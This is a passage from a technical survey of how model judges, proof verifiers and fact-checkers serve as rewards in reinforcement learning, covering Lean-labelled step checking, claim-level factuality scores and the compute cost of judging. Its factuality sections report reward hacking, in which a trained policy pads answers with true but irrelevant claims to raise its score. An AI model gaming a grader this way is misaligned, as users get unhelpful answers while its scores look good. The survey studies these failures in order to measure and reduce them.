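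If Lean accepts the whole proof, every prose step counts as correct. Otherwise, the first step that Lean rejects and all later steps count as incorrect. A second model discards proofs that Lean rejected only because of the formal notation. This method labelled 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs without human annotation.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3-4B to label the prose steps. For a proof that contains both sound and faulty steps, the main part of the reward is the share of sound steps that the model accepts multiplied by the share of faulty steps that it rejects. A model that accepts every step or rejects every step therefore earns none of this part. For comparison, they trained the same model on PRM800K, an older set of human labels for short mathematics solutions.

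| Test | Untrained | Trained on human labels | Trained on Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

On LeanPRM-Bench, the verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. The benchmark's proofs come from the same process as the verifier's training data, so the other tests are better evidence. On IMO-GradingBench, which uses human grades of olympiad proofs, commercial models without this training scored 81 to 85, well above the small verifier.

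Checking also seems to be a separate skill from solving. Training the same model to solve problems left its score on LeanPRM-Bench almost unchanged, at 48.3.

Lean's verdicts are exact, but it may reject a clumsy formal version of a sound step, so the labels aren't fully reliable. Claude Opus 5 audited 60 steps labelled as errors, from the two most common types of error in the final data, and judged 26 sound. A verifier trained on such labels may become too strict. When the trained verifier had to pick a correct proof from 16 attempts, it succeeded 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for random choice, so it might be a weak reward for training a proof writer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using it as a reward but haven't tried it.

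### Checking a proof in parts

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the proof easier to check instead of training a better judge. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each of which states its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The judge checks each module separately and assumes that any other modules cited in it are correct. A final step combines the judge's reports and filters out minor objections. Each check covers about the same amount of text however long the proof is. LongReward similarly keeps each reading short when documents are long.

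In one olympiad solution, an early result shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step concludes from this that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. This doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two statements are easy to confuse in a long proof, but the module places them next to each other.

Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary judge that used the same model:

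- On 200 AI-written solutions to contest problems, both found about 90% of the faulty steps in eight runs, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer sound steps.
- On 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors later disclosed, the modular method found more errors, but both methods still missed roughly 40% after eight runs.
- On 16 attempts at research problems, with 24 errors that expert referees had identified, the modular method found 66% in one run and the ordinary judge 54%. About three quarters of the errors that each method reported were real.

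The rewriting step can distort a proof, so the researchers have a model compare the two versions and fix any differences. Splitting up the text also makes some contradictions harder to find. If two modules of the bridge report give different closing dates and neither cites the other, no single check includes both dates. A long report would need a separate search for contradictions, like the one Li and colleagues used.

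### Does this carry over to law, medicine and policy?

Barkallah and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics, though they expect it to work in other fields, such as the empirical sciences. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend theirs to fields where a program can check parts of an argument, for example with software tests or scientific simulators.

One reason for doubt is that new facts can defeat a good argument outside mathematics. For example, a lawyer's argument that a contract is binding may fail if someone discovers that one of the signatories was fifteen. Arguments in law and policy also leave many premises unstated, and experts may disagree about which of them need a defence. Standards for what needs justification differ even in mathematics. Training on Lean labels hardly improved the score on ProcessBench, which is less strict and counts a missing justification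 as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

Model judges have done well on some narrower tasks in law. *LEXam* (2025) draws on 340 law exams and supplies reference answers and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as identifying the issue and applying the rule. A panel of model judges graded the reasoning steps much as experts did, but a new legal opinion has no reference answer to compare it with. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a model judge found 76% of the self-contradictions in legal documents, and 74% of the contradictions it reported were real.

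In medicine, ordinary programs can check some steps. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A majority vote of judges found 87% of the faults and a rule-based checker found 71%, but together they found 97%. In 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted, the checker also found nine where the agent was right not to place an order but had never retrieved the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. A program could check fewer steps in a policy report, but it could still check the dates and arithmetic.

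The procedures are more likely to carry over to policy reports than the accuracy figures. A judge of policy reports can list faults and have a second model confirm each one, and an expert can check a listed fault much faster than a whole report. But DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learned from expert scores on a scale with fairly clear standards, and policy experts may not agree on what deserves a 0.5. Policy arguments also depend on premises about the world, so a judge that checks only logic would give full marks to a valid argument from a false premise.

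## Can a judge check facts well enough to serve as a reward?

A judge has to check facts as well as logic to catch false premises. The simplest way is to ask the judge whether each statement is true. But without an outside source, the judge can rely only on what it learned in training, usually from much the same text the policy was trained on.

Suppose a popular website gives the wrong closing date for a town's old bridge, and both the judge and the model being trained have learned that date. The judge gives high scores to answers with the wrong date and low scores to answers with the right one, so training with GRPO makes the error more common. Running the judge ten times won't help, because it will probably repeat the mistake each time.

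*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an outside source changes a model's estimate of factual accuracy. Human annotators found that Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in short biographies written by ChatGPT. When ChatGPT judged the same biographies from memory, it estimated 90.1%. With relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, its estimate fell to 65.1%.

Newer models contain more factual knowledge, but they still accept many unsupported claims. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested several models without search on human-labelled claims. Qwen3-8B accepted 90% of the unsupported claims, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42%.

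### Checking one claim at a time

FActScore introduced the procedure that most later work, including LongReward, builds on. It splits an answer into short claims, searches for evidence on each one, and marks each as supported or not. The score, called *factual precision*, is the share of claims that are supported. Min and colleagues chose units smaller than a sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They checked the claims against Wikipedia, which suits biographies better than most other subjects.

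SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, extended the method to other topics by searching the web. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes how a language-model agent splits the answer into facts, writes search queries for each fact and judges it from the results. SAFE also rewrites vague claims so they make sense on their own, and discards claims that seem irrelevant.

Both methods try to check everything, including opinions and figures of speech. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE split a sentence about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, one of which was that Longwood House is a place. This distorts the score, because one sentence counts several times and some of the claims are trivially true. VeriScore extracts only *verifiable* claims, which describe events or states that a reliable source could confirm, and skips advice, fiction and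 opinion. Three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

Claims extracted from an answer rarely misstate it. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the answer. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a claim and finding evidence about it.

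### "Unsupported" does not mean "false"

Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with up to ten search results each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". The search results contradicted only 6% of the 144 claims in this combined group.

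A policy trained on this score therefore learns to avoid statements that a web search can't easily confirm, whether or not they are true. Song and colleagues found that supported claims tended to resemble encyclopedia sentences, while claims that connect two facts were supported less often. One example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A search may confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other.

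This bias favours one kind of answer over another, so it doesn't cancel within a GRPO group. In a report on the bridge, "the ferry cut its fares" and "traffic on the bridge fell" would probably pass. "Traffic fell because the ferry cut its fares" might not, even if a historian could defend it. Some of this pressure is useful, since it discourages conclusions that go beyond the evidence. But it could also teach a policy to list facts and leave out the explanation the user asked for.

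Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity AI, an assistant that searches the web. Thirteen directly contradicted Wikipedia, seven were missing from Wikipedia pages that should have mentioned them, five were subjective, and three were annotators' mistakes.

### Turning checked claims into a reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (August 2025, revised July 2026), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta used VeriScore as the main part of a GRPO reward. They wanted to train a model to reason about facts before answering, because existing reasoning models scored poorly on VeriScore. On six sets of questions that call for long factual answers, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without a reasoning step.

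The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, was first trained on about 3,000 example answers, each the most precise of ten attempts. It was then trained with GRPO on about 4,000 questions, such as how saltwater barriers protect aquifers, with four answers per question. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, extracted and checked the claims, and many checks ran in parallel to make VeriScore fast enough for training.

The reward for an answer in the required format was:

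reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference response, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims with support. The first term is factual precision with a small adjustment, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The reference response comes from the original Llama-3.1-8B, which also decides whether the policy's answer is better. The reference response is only a baseline, so it may contain errors.

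Chen and colleagues add 1 to T so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The adjustment also favours longer answers:

| Answer | Plain precision (F ÷ T) | First term of the reward (F ÷ (T + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 supported claim out of 1 | 100% | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| 9 out of 10 | 90% | 9 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.82 |
| 45 out of 50 | 90% | 45 ÷ 51 ≈ 0.88 |

Plain precision ranks the one-claim answer first, but the adjusted version ranks it last. Adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term whenever the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the term's current value. A policy that has made one supported claim therefore gains on average by adding a second that is only 60% likely to be supported. The second claim would lower the expected score under plain precision from 100% to 80%.

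The adjustment matters much less for long answers. When 45 of 50 claims are supported, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 88% likely to pass, compared with 90% under plain precision. So the adjustment discourages the policy from giving only one safe sentence, but does little to encourage it to write 50 claims instead of 40.

### True statements that don't answer the question

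Chen and colleagues trained the policy with different combinations of the three terms. The original VeriScore models checked the final answers, and GPT-4o, the held-out judge, compared each answer with one from the starting model. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two models did equally well in this comparison.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
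|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision alone as the reward, the trained model made more supported claims and less than half as many unsupported ones, yet GPT-4o usually preferred the starting model's answers. Adding a term for detail to the reward improved both precision and detail, but the trained model's win rate against the starting model fell to 36.9%. The model was adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. These statements are easy to get right, so they raise both precision and detail.

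When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, noted that it had few details about his work, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore can't detect this kind of reward hacking because it doesn't check whether a claim helps answer the question. A different claim checker would probably miss it too. GPT-4o's comparison of whole answers exposed the problem.

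The relevance term mostly solved the problem, at a cost of 1.6 points of precision. How well it works depends on the weight for detail, as two invented answers show. One has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and beats the reference response. The other has 72 claims, 60 of them supported, but is mostly background and loses to the reference response. Taking the logarithm as natural, their rewards are:

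| Detail weight (λ) | Focused answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.832 | 0.822 |
| 0.01 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| 0.1 | 1.175 | 1.233 |

At the highest weight, the padded answer scores highest, so training reinforces it. Similarly, in the experiments, the win rate fell from 54.4% without the detail term to 51.8% with a weight of 0.01 and 45.7% with a weight of 0.1.

Chen and colleagues consider the first two settings reasonable, but the main model they report has a detail weight of zero, meaning it received no explicit reward for detail. It still made 23% more supported claims than the starting model. The adjustment to precision probably explains little of this increase, since the answers already contained dozens of claims. The relevance judge may have scored detailed answers higher, but the model trained on precision alone improved by about as much. The policy could apparently replace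 many of its unsupported claims with supported ones without any extra reward for doing so.

Precision rose from 60.0% to 79.4% on LongFact, a set of questions about particular people, places and things, and from 25.9% to 47.1% on biographies. More than half of the claims in the trained model's biographies therefore still lacked support.

DPO had nearly the same average precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs for precision, with no term for relevance, so this is not a fair test of DPO against GRPO. GRPO with precision alone is a closer comparison, and it had a win rate of 43.5%. Training online seems to have helped somewhat, and the relevance term helped more.

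### How much of the gain is real?

Chen and colleagues did no human validation, citing the cost, which Min and colleagues put at $4 per answer. They acknowledge that the policy may have adapted to the quirks of VeriScore. As a partial safeguard, they used different models for the final check, but those models followed the same procedure with the same search engine, so both versions could easily misjudge the same claim.

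A gain of 23 points is probably too large to be only an artefact of the checker. The trained model also had a higher win rate with GPT-4o as the judge, and the published examples show a change in its answers. For example, when asked about New York's Bellevue Hospital, the starting model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among its psychiatrists, while the trained model named no staff. Still, the published figures can't rule out that some of the gain came from replacing true claims that are hard to confirm with true claims that are easy to confirm.

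A small human study would have helped to settle this. Checking 100 answers from each of the two models would cost about $800, at $4 per answer. The $4 figure is a 2023 estimate for biographies with 26 to 41 facts, about as many as the trained model's answers contain, so the cost should be similar apart from changes in pay.

### Checking facts without a live search

At Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, moved the searching to before training. For each question, the policy's base model writes eight answers. (A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training.) A second model extracts the claims, and a third, Qwen2.5-72B, checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. The results go into two resources:

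- The *checklist* contains the most important supported claims for that question, about 11 on average for the 14-billion-parameter model.
- The *truthfulness model* is a copy of the base model that learns from the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true. It has no access to Wikipedia when it does this.

During GRPO, the reward has three factual parts. *Recall* is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. *Checklist precision* is the share of the items it addresses that it gets right. *Truthfulness* is the truthfulness model's average score across all of the answer's claims. Smaller terms cover general quality, format and excessive length.

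Suppose that an answer about the bridge states eight of 11 checklist items correctly, contradicts one and omits two. Its recall is 8 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.73, and its checklist precision is 8 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.89. If its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.85, then with the weights in the main experiment the factual part of the reward is:

0.25 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.85 ≈ 0.83

The checklist makes it harder to raise the reward with irrelevant facts, because its items come from answers to the question. A reward for truthfulness alone lacks this protection. The following results are for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with the base model's on LongFact and a harder set called Factory.

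| Reward | FActScore | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 46.8% | – | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| Both, with the weights above | 61.2% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

As in the Meta study, the reward that produced the highest precision also produced answers that did poorly with the held-out judge. These answers were too cautious and covered much less, whereas those in the Meta study were padded. When the model was trained on the checklist alone, its precision on LongFact fell slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%, but GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the base model's 95% of the time. GPT-4.1 was told to rank answers on both factuality and comprehensiveness, and comprehensiveness seems to have decided most of the comparisons. The base model was also easy to beat because it had never learned to answer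 questions well.

The truthfulness model also has the problem of shared beliefs, since it starts from the same base model as the policy and therefore with the same misconceptions. Training it on verdicts based on Wikipedia corrects some of these, but only for claims that appeared in the eight sample answers or resemble them. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the 14-billion-parameter version judged 83.5% correctly, compared with 81.0% for the base model with a few examples in its prompt. The labels for this test came from Qwen2.5-72B, not people.

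Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce the base model's errors. They intend it to draw out facts a model has already learned, not to teach it new ones, and the results are promising for that purpose. But Qwen2.5-72B both labelled the claims for training and graded the factuality tests, and for FActScore it used the same copy of Wikipedia in both steps. If Qwen2.5-72B tends to misread a certain kind of evidence, the tests would count the resulting errors as improvements.

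The method also treats uncertain claims differently from VeriScore. The truthfulness model doesn't learn from claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, so training doesn't automatically penalise a true claim for being obscure. But the model also has no examples of obscure claims that deserve doubt.

### How often are the checkers wrong?

People mostly agree about whether search results support a claim. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators gave the same label to 82% of the claims they all checked. Measured against human labels, VeriScore's trained verifier, which Chen and colleagues used for their final results, had an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1, which penalizes both missed and mistaken labels. The labeled claims came from older models, before any policy had been trained against VeriScore.

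FActScore's smaller reported error is not directly comparable with this. Min and colleagues report a gap of less than 2 percentage points between the automatic and human scores, averaged over a whole set of biographies. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in such an average, but they may not cancel when GRPO ranks individual answers to one question. The best version of the checker also depended on which model had written the biographies. The version that came within 0.4 points for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity AI. A checker that is accurate for a policy at the start of training may therefore become less accurate as the policy changes.

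EAVer provides a more recent comparison, and its main test, FaStFact-Bench, has 6,954 human-labeled claims. The table includes VeriFastScore, a small model that Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained to imitate VeriScore in a single step. *Macro-F1* gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, so a checker that accepts everything scores badly.

| Checker | Web searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
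|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B from memory | 0 | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 from memory | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer (based on Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

Searching doesn't guarantee a better checker. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 had higher macro-F1 from memory than all four of the older search-based methods, and SAFE accepted more unsupported claims than either model. But the comparison is rough because it counts only claims that closely match the wording of a claim on the human annotators' list, and the older methods often split the text differently. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore may have done better or worse on the many claims it left out.

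EAVer is an agent that controls its own searches. It groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each one. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it searches, writes a short note on the evidence and uses the note for every claim in the group. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,447 demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.8, which had access to the correct labels. They tested EAVer only as a checker and did not use it to train a policy.

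The confidence rule avoids many searches, but it makes EAVer rely partly on memory again. If EAVer and the policy are both confident in the same false claim, EAVer may never look it up. On the test set based on VeriScore's labels, EAVer was right on 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence claims. Medium-confidence claims may be the hardest because they often seem familiar. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which are easy to confuse.

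*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about evidence. It uses GRPO to train a model to search for evidence and then label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A correct "supported" or "refuted" label earns the full label reward only if the model also cites every piece of known evidence. It earns half if the model cites more than half of the evidence and nothing otherwise, so a lucky guess from memory earns very little. Training raised the share of claims with both the right label and the right evidence by up to 30 percentage points. But the data included only claims that GPT-4o had handled perfectly when given the evidence. This filter removed about 30% of the data, probably including many of the hardest claims. Larger models were also more confident and less likely to answer that the evidence was insufficient.

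A checker with high error rates can still provide a useful reward if its errors are random. Suppose it accepts half of all unsupported claims, roughly VeriScore's rate in the table, and rejects 10% of supported ones. An answer with 60% of its claims supported would score 74% on average, and one with 80% supported would score 82%. The better answer still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to eight, so chance will reverse the order more often.

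A checker's errors are unlikely to be random. It is more likely to accept a false claim that sounds plausible and to reject a true one that the web hardly covers. Training reinforces the claims that pass, so the false claims that remain will increasingly be ones the checker can't catch. An error rate measured on ordinary answers may therefore understate the checker's error rate on the trained model's answers.

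## Can judging keep pace with training?

A checker that searches the web for every claim can take minutes to grade one answer, while online training needs hundreds of grades for each model update. *DORA* (2026), which describes a system for large-scale training, divides a training step into three stages. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes answers, the judge and any other graders assign rewards, and the software uses those rewards to update the policy. In ordinary, or *synchronous*, training, the next step can't begin until every answer in the current one is finished and graded.

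GRPO makes this wait hard to avoid because an answer's advantage depends on its group's average grade. If only seven of eight grades have arrived, the software can't calculate any of the eight advantages. When grading is slower than writing, the graphics processors (GPUs) that train the policy sit idle.

Li and colleagues at Baidu timed a training step on 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, once with FActScore and live searches as the reward and once with their own reward, which requires no searches.

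| Part of the step | FActScore | Search-free reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 35 s | 35 s |
| Grading them | 1,056 s | 127 s |
| Other work, such as updating the policy | 50 s | 50 s |
| Total | 1,141 s | 212 s |

With FActScore, grading took 93% of the time in each training step. The whole step later became 5.4 times faster and grading alone about eight times faster, although the Baidu team reports the 5.4 figure as the speed-up in grading. A slow reward also delays other tasks, because a run that mixes factual questions with mathematics has to wait for the slowest grader.

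A judge's speed can be measured by its *latency*, the time between sending it an answer and receiving the grade, or its *throughput*, the number of grades it produces in a given time. At each step of the Baidu experiments, FActScore graded 512 answers (eight for each of 64 questions) in 1,056 seconds. This is a throughput of about one answer every two seconds, but its latency was much longer. In a separate test on two H100s, FActScore took 198 seconds per answer when it made its calls one after another, and 10.6 seconds with up to 100 calls running at once. Running calls in parallel reduces latency but not the total work, so it stops helping once the hardware is fully busy.

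### Counting the calls

LongReward's short readings require many calls. The following count is arithmetic from the method's description, not a measurement. Suppose the document has 32,768 tokens and the answer makes 15 factual statements:

- The judge extracts relevant points from each of eight chunks of 4,096 tokens (8 calls).
- It checks each statement against five retrieved passages (15 calls).
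- It scores helpfulness, scores logicality, splits the answer into statements and scores completeness (4 calls).

That makes 27 calls per answer. The eight extractions depend only on the document and the question, so they can be reused for all the answers to one question. Ten answers then need 8 + 10 × 19 = 198 calls instead of 270.

For ten answers, sharing the extractions cuts the number of calls by 27% and the amount of document text the judge reads by about 70%. The reduction in text is larger because the extractions cover all 32,768 tokens of the document, while the 15 checks for each answer use only about 9,600 tokens of retrieved passages.

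The latency could still be short. The judge has to split an answer before checking its statements and finish the extractions before scoring completeness, but the other calls can run in parallel. With enough hardware, a grade would take about as long as two consecutive calls plus a search. Throughput is the harder problem, because a GRPO step with 64 documents and eight answers each would need 10,240 calls, even with shared extractions. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by grading ten answers per question once, before DPO training began.

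### What judging has cost in practice

For the factuality reward described in the previous section, Chen and colleagues at Meta cut VeriScore's average time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The original version processed an answer one sentence at a time. The new one sends all the sentences to the model together, runs the web searches in parallel, and then checks all the claims together. This required eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 H100 GPUs. Training the policy, which had only 8 billion parameters, used another 32 GPUs, and generating its answers used eight more.

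A judge that reasons before grading can use just as much compute without running any searches. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each to train the policy and another four to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step. It used about 7,680 GPU-hours in total, half of them for judging.

Shorter reasoning takes less compute but makes a judge less accurate. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote an average of 982, 200 and 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict. Their agreement with the much larger gpt-oss-120b was 89.3, 86.0 and 79.9 out of a perfect 100. The middle version used 80% fewer reasoning tokens than the longest and scored only 3.3 points lower, but the policies trained with the two judges that reasoned less did worse on average when gpt-oss-120b graded them.

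Pairwise judging multiplies the computation again. A group of eight answers requires at least 28 comparisons of two answers each, so the judge reads at least 56 answers instead of eight. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware.

### Comparing answers without comparing every pair

One way to reduce the number of comparisons is to pick one answer at random as a *pivot* and compare the others only with it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a version that asks about each pair in both orders, which takes 14 calls for eight answers, instead of the 56 needed to compare every pair. But as *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out, the rewards then depend on which answers are compared. If the pivot is the best answer, the other seven all lose to it, and the verdicts don't show which of them is second best.

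A tournament gives each answer more varied opponents. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight answers per prompt and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. In a knockout, the judge compares answers in pairs and the winner advances, which takes seven calls. In the other format, the judge sees four answers at once and picks two to advance, which takes three calls. An answer earns a point for each win, and repeating the tournament with the answers shuffled can give a finer ranking. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, with call counts calculated from each design. Before this training, the model scored 32.1.

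| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score per answer | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Every pair | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Knockout, three times | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Knockout, four times | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Groups of four, once | 3 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| Groups of four, three times | 9 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Groups of four, eight times | 24 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

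A single tournament with groups of four beat comparing every pair, using about a tenth as many calls. But the results are inconsistent. Running that tournament three times did worse than running it once, and the best knockout after one pass fell behind after two. Much of the variation is probably chance, so the table is weak evidence for any one design. Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final test, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

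Developers can also get more information from separate grades without extra calls. Liu and colleagues averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, instead of taking the most likely score. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4. Two answers that would both have received a 7 can then get different rewards.

### Smaller judges and work done in advance

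The judges that need the least compute generate no text. Li, Chang and colleagues built one such judge, PrefBERT, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025). It has 150 million parameters, reads a reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5, then used it as the reward in GRPO. For comparison, they trained the same policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reward model that is 20 times PrefBERT's size and doesn't use a reference answer.

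GPT-4 gave the policy trained with PrefBERT 3.98 out of 5 and the one trained with the larger reward model 3.99, but human annotators preferred the PrefBERT policy. They rated 51% of its answers at least 4, compared with 32% for the other policy and 38% for the model before training. The larger reward model had favoured longer answers, and the policy trained with it wrote 710 words on average, compared with 258 for the PrefBERT policy. That run also took ten hours longer because longer answers take more time to generate, so a judge that favours length can slow training even if it grades quickly.

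The annotators were four of the paper's authors, though they didn't know which model had written which answer. PrefBERT's main limitation for long-context work is that it needs a reference answer for every prompt. The reference answers in these experiments averaged 185 words, and the policy could write at most 1,024 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how well PrefBERT would judge 6,000-word reports. It also has no access to a source document, so it can't check whether a detail missing from the reference is true.

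Baidu's search-free reward saves time during training by running its searches beforehand. In the two-H100 test, VeriScore processed about 334,000 input tokens per answer and FActScore about 57,000, while the search-free reward processed about 1,450. The preparation took around 20 hours on four H100s. Since each training step is 929 seconds shorter, the time saved makes up for the preparation time after about 78 steps, and the main run had roughly 410. Li and colleagues describe the prepared material as reusable across model sizes, but they built a separate set for each of their three sizes.

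The saving comes with some loss of accuracy. The truthfulness model misjudges about one in six test claims, and the model that compares answers with the checklist was right on 73 of 81 English test questions. Neither can look up a claim that the preparation didn't cover.

*Caching*, which means storing a result and reusing it, reduces the computation needed for judging. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a rubric for each of 13,000 prompts before training, so the expensive model ran only once per prompt. A smaller open model then marked the answers against these rubrics. Ordinary programs, also written in advance, checked requirements such as length limits and forbidden words without calling a judge. However, mistakes in a cached result persist. If LongReward's extraction step misses the councillor's ferry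 in the town history, every answer in every group is scored against the same incomplete list.

Developers could also check only a sample of the statements in each answer. Checking five statements instead of 15 reduces the earlier count from 27 calls to 17. But if three of the 15 statements are false, a random sample of five misses all three 26% of the time, and the answer then gets full marks for faithfulness. Sampling doesn't favour any particular kind of answer, so the errors should average out over many groups, but each update becomes less reliable.

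### Grading in advance or at the same time

With offline preference data, training doesn't have to wait for the judge. Chen and colleagues ran DPO on 16 H100s, compared with 72 for GRPO and its graders. However, they graded more answers for DPO. To build the DPO pairs, they graded ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions, or about 40,000 answers, while for GRPO they graded four per question, or about 16,000. Offline grading can run slowly on whatever hardware is free, but the grades go out of date as the policy changes.

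*Asynchronous grading* keeps training online but runs the judge at the same time as other stages. In its mildest form, the judge grades each answer as soon as it is finished, while the policy is still writing the others. Answer lengths vary widely, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that waiting for the longest answers leaves hardware idle. This form doesn't make the grades any more out of date, because the update still waits for all of them. In *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for models that operate computers, the judge starts even earlier. It processes each screenshot and action as it arrives, so only the last stage of judging remains when the task ends. A judge of long reports could similarly check the first sections while the policy writes the later ones, though it would need the whole report to look for contradictions.

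Overlapping the stages hides part of the grading time, but the gain depends on keeping the judge's hardware busy. In *RollPacker* (2025), a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge used only about 22.6% of its capacity because answers arrived a few at a time. In *StageBreaker* (2026), a study of training video generators, asynchronous grading on reserved GPUs was 22% slower than sharing the same GPUs among all the stages. Both systems try to fill the idle time, and RollPacker does so by running the judge and the policy on the same GPUs.

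Training can also continue before all the grades arrive. The answers used in an update may then come from several earlier versions of the policy. *DORA* describes the usual safeguard, a limit on how many versions old an answer may be. A limit of two allows an answer written two updates ago but not three. A higher limit leaves less hardware idle but trains the policy on more answers it might no longer give.

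### When a verdict doesn't arrive

A judge called thousands of times per training step will sometimes fail to return a usable grade. Liu and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of their judges' replies were badly formed before reinforcement learning, often because the judge repeated itself or never stopped. Afterwards, the rate was below 1%. Even a low rate matters when a grade combines many calls. If 1% of calls fail at random, about 24% of answers that need 27 calls will have at least one failure.

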